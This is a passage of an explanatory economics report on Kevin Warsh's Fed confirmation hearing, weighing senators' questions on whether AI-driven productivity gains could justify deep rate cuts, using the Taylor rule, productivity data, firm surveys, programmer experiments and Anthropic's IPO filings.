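More than twice as many economists expected AI to raise inflation as expected it to lower inflation by more than 0.2 points. The Financial Times, as quoted in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*, emphasized the large middle group, who thought the effect would be negligible. Jonathan Wright of Johns Hopkins University, a former Fed economist, was typical in that he didn't consider the AI boom a disinflationary shock but didn't expect it to be very inflationary in the near term either.

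The Clark Center also asked about the neutral rate. Of the 44 who answered, 56 percent expected little effect and 32 percent a slight rise, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Kevin Warsh Is Wrong'*. A higher neutral rate would be a reason for a higher policy rate. Two thirds of the panel agreed with Warsh on shrinking the balance sheet and wanted it below $6 trillion within two years.

"Reject" fairly describes these two-year results. But the poll did not cover whether AI justified a rate cut, or what it would do to inflation over ten years. Its 45 respondents were also macroeconomists, who may know little about how fast AI is improving, and AI has advanced quickly since they answered. The poll was still good evidence for Van Hollen's purpose, because its two-year horizon ran to February 2028, fourteen months past his deadline, and few of the economists expected much disinflation even by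 then.

### How large a boom a 1 percent rate would need

A simple formula shows how far the economy was from needing a rate of 1 percent. The Stanford economist John Taylor proposed it in 1993 as a rough description of how the Fed set rates, and economists have used versions of it ever since:

policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral rate is measured after subtracting inflation, so adding inflation back gives an ordinary interest rate. The next term adds half a point for every point of inflation above the 2 percent target. The last term adds half a point for every percent by which output exceeds potential, and subtracts half a point for every percent by which it falls short. Because inflation appears twice, a one-point rise in inflation raises the policy rate by one and a half points, which makes borrowing more expensive even after inflation.

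If the neutral rate is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent and the output gap is zero, the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0, or 4.5 percent. A gap of about zero fits Warsh's statement that the economy was close to full employment. The actual rate in April 2026 was about 3.6 percent, already almost a point lower.

For the rule to give a rate of 1 percent, the output gap has to lower the rate by 3.5 points. Each percent of negative gap lowers it by half a point, so the gap has to be minus 7 percent. If inflation falls to 2 percent, the rule gives 3 percent with no gap, and a rate of 1 percent requires a gap of minus 4 percent. Fed officials' median forecast for core inflation in 2026, cited in an April survey by the New York Fed, was 2.7 percent. At that level of inflation, the gap has to be about minus 6 percent.

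By a common rule of thumb, output falls about 2 percent below potential for each extra percentage point of unemployment. An output gap of minus 7 percent would therefore imply unemployment of almost 8 percent, or about six million more people out of work than in April 2026. Unemployment was close to that rate, and interest rates were near zero, when Bernanke gave the speech Van Hollen quoted, but Van Hollen had specified decent growth and no recession.

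In theory, AI could also open the output gap by raising potential output while actual output keeps growing as before. Forecasters in the Reuters poll expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent in 2026. If output was at potential when the year began, potential output would have to grow by about 10 percent in one year to open a gap of minus 7 percent, or by almost 7 percent to open a gap of minus 4 percent.

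Published estimates of AI's effect are much smaller. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects a number of them to calibrate an economic model. They include 0.1 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth a year from Haskel, 0.68 to 1.3 points from Aghion and Bunel, and 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs. The highest is just under 2 points. (Some of these refer to labor productivity and others to total factor productivity, which measures output per unit of labor and capital combined, so the comparison is rough.)

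*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) also gives an estimate near the top of this range. It uses experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers to project how much better AI will make people at their tasks. It then multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 percent) by the average gain on those tasks (175 percent) and by labor's share of costs (57 percent). The result is about 20 percent more output over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year, which the paper treats as a possible lower bound.

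If AI added 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, it would raise potential output by about 1.4 percent between the hearing and the end of December. If nobody spent any more as a result, the output gap would be minus 1.4 percent and the rule would give 3.8 percent, still above the actual rate. A more generous assumption is that the same boom also lowers inflation. If labor is 60 percent of costs, wages don't respond and firms pass on the whole saving at once, inflation falls by 1.2 points to 1.8 percent, and the rule gives 2 percent.

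| Case, with a neutral rate of 1 percent | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy at potential in April 2026 | 3% | 0 | 4.5% |
| AI adds 2 points a year to potential | 3% | −1.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, and inflation falls | 1.8% | −1.4% | 2.0% |
| Gap needed for 1 percent, inflation at target | 2% | −4% | 1.0% |
| Gap needed for 1 percent, inflation unchanged | 3% | −7% | 1.0% |

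Most of the estimates date from 2023 to 2025, and newer AI systems may do better. But even if AI added 4 points a year and left inflation unchanged, the rule would still give about 3.1 percent at the end of December.

The assumption that nobody spends more is also unrealistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that AI investment did a lot to sustain demand in the first three quarters of 2025, though headline figures overstate its contribution because much of the hardware is imported. MNI's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* reports that Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed pointed to Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where data centers had helped cause a shortage of heating and cooling workers. Such spending makes the output gap less negative, which raises the rate the rule gives.

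### What the formula leaves out

The result depends on the neutral rate, which nobody can observe. Lowering the assumed neutral rate by one point shrinks the required gap by two points. If the neutral rate were zero, a policy rate of 1 percent would need a gap of minus 5 percent with inflation at 3 percent, or minus 2 percent with inflation at 2 percent.

Economists disagree about whether the neutral rate has risen or fallen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe an argument that it has risen in recent years, partly because investors expect larger government deficits. The investment firm PIMCO looked at how bond markets reacted to releases of large AI models since 2023 and concluded that investors were lowering their estimates of the neutral rate. PIMCO's finding gives Warsh some support. But with inflation at target and no output gap, the neutral rate would have to be minus 1 percent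 after inflation to justify the 1 percent rate Trump wanted.

The weight on the output gap also varies between versions of the rule. Some use 1 where Taylor used 0.5, which halves the required gaps to minus 3.5 and minus 2 percent. Both are still larger than the 1.4 percent gap that the highest published estimate implies by December.

The formula has no term for the balance sheet, Warsh's second tool. It treats inflation from an oil shock like any other inflation, although he wanted the Fed to look past one-off price changes. It also uses current figures, and his main complaint was that the Fed relied on them too much. These are good reasons for the Fed not to follow the rule mechanically. They could justify a rate half a point or a point below the rule's, which is roughly where the rate already was, but they don't come close to justifying one three and a half points below.

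### Whether lags rescue the argument

In his final answer, Warsh said that monetary policy works with "long and variable lags", which he put at six to twelve months, so it was hard to judge policy by its immediate results. He said this was his only concern about how Van Hollen had framed the question.

Rate cuts take time to raise demand, which is a good reason to act early. If the Fed knew that potential output would jump in 2027, it should start cutting in 2026. If it waited for the statistics, the extra demand would arrive months late, and people who could have had jobs would go without them in the meantime.

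But Van Hollen had asked whether a cut to 1 percent would raise prices, and a lag affects only the timing of any increase. By Warsh's figures, a cut in December 2026 would affect the economy between June and December 2027.

That does give AI another year. At 2 points a year, the highest published estimate, it would add about 3.4 percent to potential by the end of 2027. If inflation had returned to 2 percent by then and demand had not responded to AI at all, the rule would give about 1.3 percent, which is about the best case one can make for Trump's number. The rule gives 2.8 percent if inflation is still at 3 percent, and 2.6 percent if inflation is at target but AI adds only half a point a year. The Clark Center's question covered all of 2027, and only six of the 45 economists expected AI to lower inflation by more than 0.2 points.

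The delay between a rate change and its effect on inflation also makes a large early cut riskier. If the Fed cut to 1 percent and the productivity boom didn't come, inflation would start to rise six to twelve months later, and the rate increases to stop it would take another six to twelve months to work.

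## Kennedy: is the productivity talk hype from people selling stock?

Senator John Kennedy, who spoke next, began by helping Warsh. For about four minutes, his questions let Warsh deny that he would bail out his friends, promise to sell his assets and testify that Trump had never asked him to commit to a rate cut. Kennedy also got Warsh to agree that credibility was the most important thing a Fed chair has. His challenge on AI came last and took just over a minute.

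### What Kennedy asked and what Warsh answered

Kennedy said he had been hearing Warsh's argument for the last few months. As he summarized it, AI has made labor so productive that companies don't have to raise prices, so inflation isn't a problem, so the Fed can cut rates. "Do you really believe that right now?" he asked.

"No, that is not how I would characterize the story on AI," Warsh replied, according to Rev. Kennedy asked whether he hadn't said exactly that. Warsh called this the most disruptive moment in modern economic history and said AI, which he described as short for "American Ingenuity", was going to have a big effect. Kennedy, nearly out of time, stopped him and said he worried that much of the talk about AI and productivity was "a bunch of hype by people who want to sell stock and an IPO" (an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). "I'd be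 careful there," he added. Warsh said "Yes", and Kennedy's turn ended.

Warsh's "no" looks odd after five months of arguing that AI would lower inflation, but Kennedy's summary differed from his argument in two ways. Kennedy used the past tense, as if AI had already made workers much more productive, while Warsh had made a forecast. Kennedy also had him saying that inflation wasn't a problem, but Warsh told Cortez Masto a few minutes later that inflation was still not where it should be. The rest of the summary was fair. Warsh had called AI "a significant disinflationary force" and had wanted lower rates, and he never got to explain how much his support for lower rates depended on his view of AI.

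Warsh's "yes" is also ambiguous. It followed the advice to be careful, so he was probably agreeing to that, not admitting that the productivity talk was hype. He sounded confident elsewhere in the hearing. InvestmentNews quotes him as saying that in two years people would refer to AI as business capital spending, and a year after that as "just ordinary business".

Semafor and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, ended their quotation of Kennedy's warning at "sell stock", while InvestmentNews included the ending, "and an IPO". The ending makes the warning more specific, because anyone who owns shares in a chipmaker might want to sell stock, but only a private company and its backers have an IPO to sell. Several of the largest AI developers were still private in April 2026.

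"Hype" can mean that people who sell AI shares have a reason to exaggerate, that AI systems do less than their makers say, or that AI has not yet made the economy more productive, however capable it is. Someone can believe any one of these without the others. For interest rates, the effect on productivity matters most, because a forecast can come true even if the people making it hoped to profit from it.

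### The share sales of 2026

Kennedy didn't name a company, but SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed confidentially for a share sale in April, the same month as the hearing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. SpaceX published its filing on May 20 and sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed confidentially at the start of June, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* suggested that the three sales could be the most significant group of technology offerings since the dot-com era.

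Anthropic made its filing public on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, 13 times the revenue for the same months of 2025. Just over half came in the third quarter. The net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, or about $10 billion without a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements.

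The operating result, which leaves out such financing charges, was much closer to zero. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent the quarter before.

Anthropic had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. The total equals roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year. The company can meet the commitment only if revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors keep supplying money, which they will do only if they expect that growth. This gives the company a very large incentive to convince investors that the growth will come, which is the incentive Kennedy was worried about.

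Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) described the offering as larger than SpaceX's. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering closed on November 20 with a total of 1.127 billion shares sold, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

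Almost all of that money went to the company. Anthropic (2026) said in its pricing announcement that existing shareholders were selling about 24 million shares, worth some $2 billion. Insiders, whom the phrase "people who want to sell stock" might suggest, sold only about 2 percent of the shares in this offering. The company had more to gain from optimism than they did, at least on the day, because each extra dollar on the share price brought it about $1.1 billion. Pricing the shares $5 above the top of the planned range was therefore worth $5.5 billion.

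Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for investors that if people handled AI well, they could create "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said the company had to manage the technology's risks. Investors can't check a prediction about miracles before deciding whether to buy. The filing is better evidence because buyers can sue over false statements in it, and it disclosed the slower growth and the operating loss.

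The revenue is also evidence against pure hype. Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in three months, about 12 times what they had paid a year earlier, and they had no shares to promote. But a firm may buy AI because its rivals are buying it, or to find out whether it helps. The revenue shows that customers expected a benefit worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how much more they produced.

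### What Warsh himself had agreed to sell

Warsh had money at stake too. He told senators he would sell "virtually" all of his assets, Fortune (2026) reported. His agreement with the Office of Government Ethics gave him up to 90 days after confirmation to sell them. Kennedy asked whether he could hold a yard sale, and Warsh said he couldn't for most of the assets.

Warsh had not disclosed the contents of some of his investments, and Warren objected that senators had "no idea what's in them". The committee therefore couldn't work out how much of his fortune depended on AI companies. If he owned shares in any, directly or through a fund, he stood to gain from optimism about AI until he sold. Kennedy asked about the assets and about AI hype within a few minutes of each other but didn't connect the two, and nothing in the exchange suggests he suspected Warsh of talking up his own holdings.

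Kennedy had more reason to worry about whom Warsh would listen to. Warsh admired Greenspan for relying on anecdotes when official statistics lagged behind the economy. Anecdotes about AI come mostly from people who build it, invest in it or have just spent a lot of their company's money on it. These people know the technology well, but they also have a stake in its success. The issue came up again in July, when Warsh defended the investors he had chosen for a Fed task force on jobs and productivity after their credibility was questioned, FedScoop reported.

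### What AI systems can do

If Kennedy meant that the technology doesn't work, evidence since April contradicts him. As of December 2026, the best public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can work for long periods as agents, planning the steps, using other programs and correcting some of their own mistakes. By early June, Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws across major operating systems, according to The Next Web.

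In both cases, people can check the result quickly. They can see whether software runs or crashes, and whether a security flaw lets an attacker in. It takes longer to find out whether a sales plan or a piece of legal advice was good, and many jobs also involve physical work or dealing with people who want to talk to a human. A model can therefore be superb at programming without changing most of the work done in the economy.

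### Measured productivity in 2025 and 2026

Labor productivity in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in 2025, after 3.0 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The table also uses the November figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The middle column gives each quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if that pace lasted a year.

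| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.2% (before revision) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

When Kennedy asked about "right now", the latest annual figure for productivity growth was 2.5 percent. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 percent, the same as the average since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. It has recovered from a long weak spell but is well below the 3.6 percent a year that Klein gives for the computer boom.

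In July, Warsh told a House hearing that AI seemed to have made workers "a bit more productive" and that it was too early to tell whether this would last, according to FedScoop. This was much more modest than his earlier claim about the most productivity-enhancing wave of anyone's lifetime, though that claim was about the future.

The quarterly figures are also unreliable when they first come out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent. It cut that to 0.3 percent in June (Quartz, 2026), but by September the figure was back at 0.8 percent. For the second quarter, it published 1.4 percent and raised this to 2.1 percent in November. The 3.6 percent for the third quarter is preliminary and could change by as much.

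In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its productivity figures for much of 2024 and 2025 because it had lowered its count of hours worked, while its estimate of output stayed the same. The revision slightly supports Warsh's complaint about bad data, since anyone who had used the earlier figures to dismiss him would have been a little too harsh.

Kennedy's summary also included the claim that productive companies don't have to raise prices. The September release gives reason to doubt that firms were passing savings on. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unit labor cost rose only 1.4 percent, but the prices businesses received for what they added to production rose 5.0 percent. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8 percent. Workers' share of output was the lowest since the series began in 1947.

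Oil probably accounts for part of this, since a higher oil price raises oil producers' profits without raising their labor costs. The labor cost figures have since changed, and in the November release unit labor cost was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Even so, prices rose much faster than labor costs in the year to June, so slow growth in unit labor cost did not guarantee low inflation.

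### Other explanations for the growth

Some reporters were early to credit AI for faster productivity growth. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* said in January 2026 that productivity had jumped as businesses invested heavily in AI. Both happened, but the productivity figures can't show that one caused the other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical notes list new technology as one of many influences on productivity, along with investment, how fully firms use their capacity, management, and workers' skills and effort.

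Demand alone can raise or lower measured productivity. If a restaurant serves 110 customers a night instead of 100 with the same staff and no new technology, its output per hour rises by 10 percent. The Productivity Institute, a British research organization, attributed the productivity gains of 2025 to strong output with few added hours, and described the use of AI as limited but growing. Haver Analytics, a data firm, attributed weaker productivity growth over the three quarters ending in mid-2026 to slow output growth.

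Economists at the Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, saw a more lasting change, with businesses getting more out of roughly the same amount of labor for several quarters. They suggested that greater efficiency, better matches between workers and jobs, and early effects of AI might explain this. Matches can improve when fewer people change jobs, because employees who stay learn the work. Hiring was very weak in early 2026, so better matching is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation.

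The timing isn't much evidence for AI's effect either. Productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, although AI models were better and more widely used in 2025. Average growth measured from late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, is also higher than in the 2010s. AI may still have prevented a sharper slowdown in 2025, since other influences were also changing.

The gap between manufacturing and services is weak evidence at best for Warsh's argument. Manufacturing productivity rose by only 1.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, half the rate for all nonfarm businesses, so the gains were mostly in services. That fits his argument, because today's AI should help most with office work. But manufacturing also lagged in the 2010s, when its productivity grew by 0.1 percent a year.

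### Surveys of firms and workers

To isolate AI's effect, researchers have to survey the people who use it or run experiments. The broadest survey of firms is *Firm Data on AI*, which Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues published in February 2026. It covered almost 6,000 senior executives at firms chosen to represent the economies of the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years.

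The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by a modest 1.4 percent in total over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Many of them were paying for AI and had no shares in it to sell. But they may be poor judges of the gain, because on average they used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week.

Workers report larger effects than their bosses do. For the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a national sample of working-age Americans how much longer their work would have taken without AI. The time saved came to 1.6 percent of all working hours, including those of people who didn't use AI. They estimated that this could have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, again a little under half a point a year.

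If that is right, AI was already adding something to productivity by 2025, and Kennedy's word "hype" is too strong. But the estimate assumes that people knew how much time they saved and used that time to produce more. An experiment with programmers gives a reason to doubt the first assumption.

### Experiments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the experiment in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who were working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Otherwise, they might have used AI mainly on the easy tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

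The first experiment had only sixteen programmers, and they knew their projects very well, which left them less to gain from help. The tools have also improved a lot since then. When METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and newer tools, it reported in February 2026 that returning participants were about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought both were probably too low, because some programmers now refused to do certain tasks if they might have to work without AI. Those refusals also suggest that the tools had become useful.

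*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the source of one of the high estimates of AI's long-run effect, covered more kinds of work. In its experiments, more than 500 people did professional tasks with one of 13 AI models of different ages. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 percent. The gains were smaller when the work required a series of steps with other software, as much office work does. On this evidence, AI's effect grows with each generation of models, so a study that finds little effect in 2025 may not predict the effect in 2027.

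All of the evidence available in December 2026 has this problem, because it takes months to recruit people, run an experiment and publish it, and the models change in the meantime. None of these surveys or experiments covered the models on sale in December, which would probably do better.

### An estimate from a seller

Anthropic is a good test of Kennedy's suspicion because it has published its own estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published in November 2025, its researchers had Claude estimate how long each task in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person without AI. The typical task would have taken about an hour and a half, and Claude cut that by about 80 percent. The researchers weighted the savings by how much each kind of task matters in the economy, and estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points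 a year to labor productivity growth for ten years if everyone adopted the models of the time.

That is more than three times the yearly gain the executives expected, though over a longer period. It would also nearly double the current growth rate. But the company that sells Claude produced this estimate, and it used Claude to do so. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they missed any time people spent checking or fixing the answers afterward.

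But in January 2026 Anthropic also published a correction that made its product look less valuable. It accounted for tasks that Claude failed to complete, which reduced the estimate to roughly 1 percentage point a year. A company interested only in hype would have kept the higher number. The lower estimate is still twice what the executives expected, and would be a big change if it happened. But like Warsh's argument, it describes what AI could do once everyone uses it, which makes it a weak guide to the economy in April 2026.

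### How saved time gets lost on the way to national output

A large gain on one task becomes a small gain for the economy because the task takes up only part of all working hours. If AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 30 percent, and those tasks take up a tenth of all working hours, it saves 3 percent of hours. If people use half of that time to produce more, output per hour rises by about 1.5 percent. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, about the size of the revisions to a single quarter's growth rate. A real effect of this size could be in the figures without anyone being able to detect it.

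People don't always use saved time to produce more. An accountant who finishes a report at three o'clock but still leaves at five has worked the same number of hours, so her measured productivity is unchanged unless she does something else of value in the last two. She may be better off, and so may her employer if she makes fewer mistakes when less rushed, but government statisticians will miss most of that.

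Work also piles up at the slowest stage. If programmers write code twice as fast but reviewers work at the old speed, the company doesn't release software any sooner. It might even hire more reviewers, which adds hours before it adds output. To get the benefit, managers have to rearrange the whole process, which tends to take years.

Spending on AI can also look like economic growth when total output hasn't changed. If a law firm pays Anthropic $1 million for Claude and bills its clients the same as before, Anthropic's sales rise by $1 million. But the law firm's contribution to output falls by $1 million, because statisticians subtract what a business buys from other businesses. Total output rises only if the lawyers handle more cases or do better work that clients pay for. So Anthropic's revenue could grow twelvefold in a year with hardly any effect on national productivity.

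The nonfarm business productivity measure misses some gains because it covers about 76 percent of the economy, leaving out government, nonprofit institutions and households. If AI helps a public school teacher plan lessons, a nonprofit hospital write up its records or a family do its taxes, measured productivity stays the same. These benefits could matter a great deal to the people who get them, but they would do little to hold down the business prices that Warsh's argument concerns.

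Firms learning to use a new technology can look less productive for a while. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this pattern before the current AI boom and called it the productivity J-curve. Employees spend hours training, cleaning up data and redesigning their work. Statisticians count those hours but not most of what they create, such as a better way of running the business. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and rises above it later, when the firm produces more without repeating the preparation.

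The J-curve is the best economic defense of Warsh against Kennedy's question, because it explains how a boom could be under way "right now" without appearing in the statistics. It would be more convincing if it predicted when the gains would appear. Weak figures are consistent with both the early stage of a boom and no boom at all, so a central banker who relies on the J-curve needs to decide in advance how long to wait for better ones.

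## Blunt Rochester: what if the gains do not arrive in time?

About an hour after Kennedy's warning, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, a former state labor secretary, put herself "in the camp with Senator Kennedy". She objected to betting on something that, as she reminded Warsh, he and Powell had both said the Fed lacked the data to understand. She didn't call the productivity talk hype, and even people who expect AI to make the economy far more productive can share her worry, because the gains may come too late to justify a rate cut made now.

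### Her two questions

Blunt Rochester first asked what would happen to policy if the surge didn't arrive as expected. Warsh talked about getting better data and studying the new investment wave. He said he had no perfect knowledge of how things would go, only "an intuition", and that the pace of change was accelerating. Before he had said what the Fed would do if he was wrong, she broke in to ask how much of his view on interest rates depended on the gains showing up quickly.

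Warsh then gave rough estimates of AI's effects, which he had not done in his Journal article. According to Rev, he guessed that building data centers "and the rest" would raise demand by "a few tenths of 1%". He said the increase in potential output "could be considerably bigger", but added, "We don't know that. We can't bank on that". He said the Fed would have to make informed judgments, and that officials who got them wrong had to "call the flag" on themselves and correct course.

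In the two sentences after "considerably bigger", Warsh described lower inflation as a possibility that the Fed shouldn't count on. Without those sentences, his answer sounds like a forecast of lower inflation, which is roughly how David Doyle of Macquarie read the testimony. If Warsh meant the two sentences literally, he could not support a rate cut because of AI alone, and his case for lower rates would have to rest on the balance sheet or on the improving inflation trend he had described to Cortez Masto.

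But Warsh never drew that conclusion. Blunt Rochester had asked how much his view of rates depended on how quickly the gains arrived, and he gave her two possible sizes for the gains but no dates. She ended by saying that she didn't want AI used as "an excuse for making good policy", presumably meaning "for not making" it. She said that Wall Street was going to be okay and that her concern was Main Street.

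### How long households would wait

Cortez Masto had raised a similar worry earlier in the hearing, when she said she didn't know how long it would take to prove Warsh's theory. She didn't mention AI, and Warsh had just explained his preference for trimmed averages, so her doubt was at least partly about how he measures inflation.

She also asked why anyone should trust his theory now when, in her view, he had been wrong before the 2008 crisis. She quoted him as saying in 2007 that subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit, had gotten a bad name, in some cases unfairly. Warsh didn't say how long families would have to wait for the gains from AI. He defended his record by saying that he had warned for years about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-backed mortgage companies, and that subprime loans were only one of many mispriced assets.

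A few minutes later, he told Hagerty that the Fed had "a short window" to bring inflation back down. In the same answer, he said that AI could make this easier "over time". Those statements are hard to combine into a case for an early rate cut, because if the window is short and AI helps slowly, the Fed has to rely mostly on interest rates to lower inflation.

### What senators asked in writing

Warren asked how much more families would pay in inflation "while the Fed waits for its models to catch up" if the Fed cut rates in the hope of an AI boom that never came. In answers published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warsh gave one joint reply to this and five other questions, most of them about jobs. He wrote that "America's economic potential is accelerating" and that he would assess inflation and the labor market using the best available data, but he did not address the possibility that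 the boom would never come.

If a mistaken rate cut added half a point to inflation for two years, prices would end up about 1 percent higher than otherwise, and a household that spends $6,000 a month would pay about $60 a month more. That extra expense would remain after inflation returned to 2 percent. Workers whose raises keep up with prices would lose little. Retirees on fixed pensions would lose the most, while people with fixed-rate mortgages would gain.

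Blunt Rochester's thirteen written questions about AI and the Fed's models were more precise than her spoken ones. She asked what thresholds Warsh would use before he built expected productivity gains into rate decisions, how he would separate observed gains from anticipated ones, and which indicators would show that his assumptions were wrong. On thresholds, he replied that measurements of productivity are "often lagging and inaccurate" and that he wanted to evaluate them better. On signs of error, he wrote that status quo practices are especially harmful when the world is changing fast, and that he looked forward to a robust debate.

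Warsh didn't need to give a formula, but he could have named a warning sign, such as faster growth in unit labor costs or a rise in inflation outside food and energy. When Warnock asked under what circumstances he would vote for a rate increase, he again declined to give forward guidance. Senators therefore could not tell what would make him admit that he had been wrong.

His promise to use the best available data is also hard to reconcile with an April 2025 speech that Warren quoted in another question. In it he said he saw little value in "data dependence" and called the national accounts stale. He had a point, because statisticians revise productivity figures heavily. But if the figures are too poor to rule out a boom, they can't confirm one either, so the risk of guessing wrong remains.

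Warsh said even less in response to the other written questions on AI. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote that Warsh had privately described AI's economic impact as the most significant challenge facing the Fed in the years ahead. Warner asked four questions about it, and Warsh replied with one sentence saying he looked forward to working with colleagues. Warren asked what would happen if the data center boom went bust, since private lenders that finance it have borrowed from banks and insurers. Warsh replied that the Fed would fulfill its responsibilities for financial stability.

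### Demand comes before supply

A company that builds a data center adds to demand straight away by hiring electricians and buying chips, steel and cement. The building adds to potential output only after it opens, other firms rent its computers, and their employees learn to produce more with them. Musalem compares the promise of AI to what economists call a "news shock", in which people hear about future gains and spend more now, while supply hasn't changed.

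The table applies this to Warsh's guess, taking "a few tenths" as 0.3 percent. The figures for potential output are invented for illustration. The last column uses John Taylor's rule, in which each percent of output gap moves the policy rate by half a point.

| Year | AI's addition to demand | AI's addition to potential | Effect on output gap | Effect on the rule's policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
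| 1 | 0.3% | 0 | +0.3% | +0.15 points |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.1% | +0.2% | +0.1 points |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.5% | −0.2% | −0.1 points |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% | −0.7% | −0.35 points |

AI justifies a slightly higher interest rate for the first two years and a lower one after that. Because rate changes take up to a year to work, the Fed might reasonably start cutting during the second year. The effects are small throughout, so on these numbers AI would be a poor reason for a large move in either direction.

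Warsh's guess covers only investment, but households can also spend money they haven't earned yet. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed warned in May that people who expect higher incomes or wealth from AI might spend more now and overheat the economy, according to investingLive's *Chicago Fed Pres. Goolsbee is speaking and says* (2026). Musalem thought soaring AI shares were already helping to support consumer spending. If this spending adds another half percent to demand in the first year, the output gap rises by 0.8 percent and the rule's rate by 0.4 points.

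A small increase in total demand can also cause large price increases where supply is slow to expand. Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed to higher prices for chips, high-tech equipment, software and construction labor, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Memory chips cost more because AI companies buy a special kind that takes up much of the industry's silicon, Levin explains, which leaves less for ordinary computers. New factories are due to open in 2027 and 2028, and until then laptops will cost more, even for people who have no interest in AI.

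By July Warsh agreed that AI would probably raise measured prices over the following twelve months. According to Axios, he argued that a one-time change in prices needn't be inflationary, because supply would respond. The new memory factories are a good example of this. His argument works if AI companies' demand levels off once the factories open. But if they order more every year, prices can keep climbing, and the Fed can no longer treat the increase as a one-time change. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said the Fed couldn't "look through" the results if AI-driven demand was sustained, The Edge Singapore reported.

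### Why faster growth can call for higher rates

A supporter of Warsh could accept this argument about timing and still expect rate cuts in a few years. The neutral-rate objection is more serious because it applies even if the productivity boom arrives.

A family that earns $60,000 a year and comes to expect $80,000 within five years has less reason to save now, and it may borrow for a car or a larger house. Firms expect new equipment to earn more, so they want to borrow too. More borrowing and less saving raise the interest rate that keeps the two in balance. If the Fed holds its own rate below that level, people try to buy more than the economy can yet produce, and prices rise.

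Textbook models reduce this to a short formula:

neutral rate = impatience + σ × expected growth

Impatience is the return people would need to postpone spending even if they expected no growth. The Greek letter sigma measures how much they dislike year-to-year changes in their spending. Economists often set sigma to 1, in which case each extra percentage point of expected growth per person adds one percentage point to the neutral rate.

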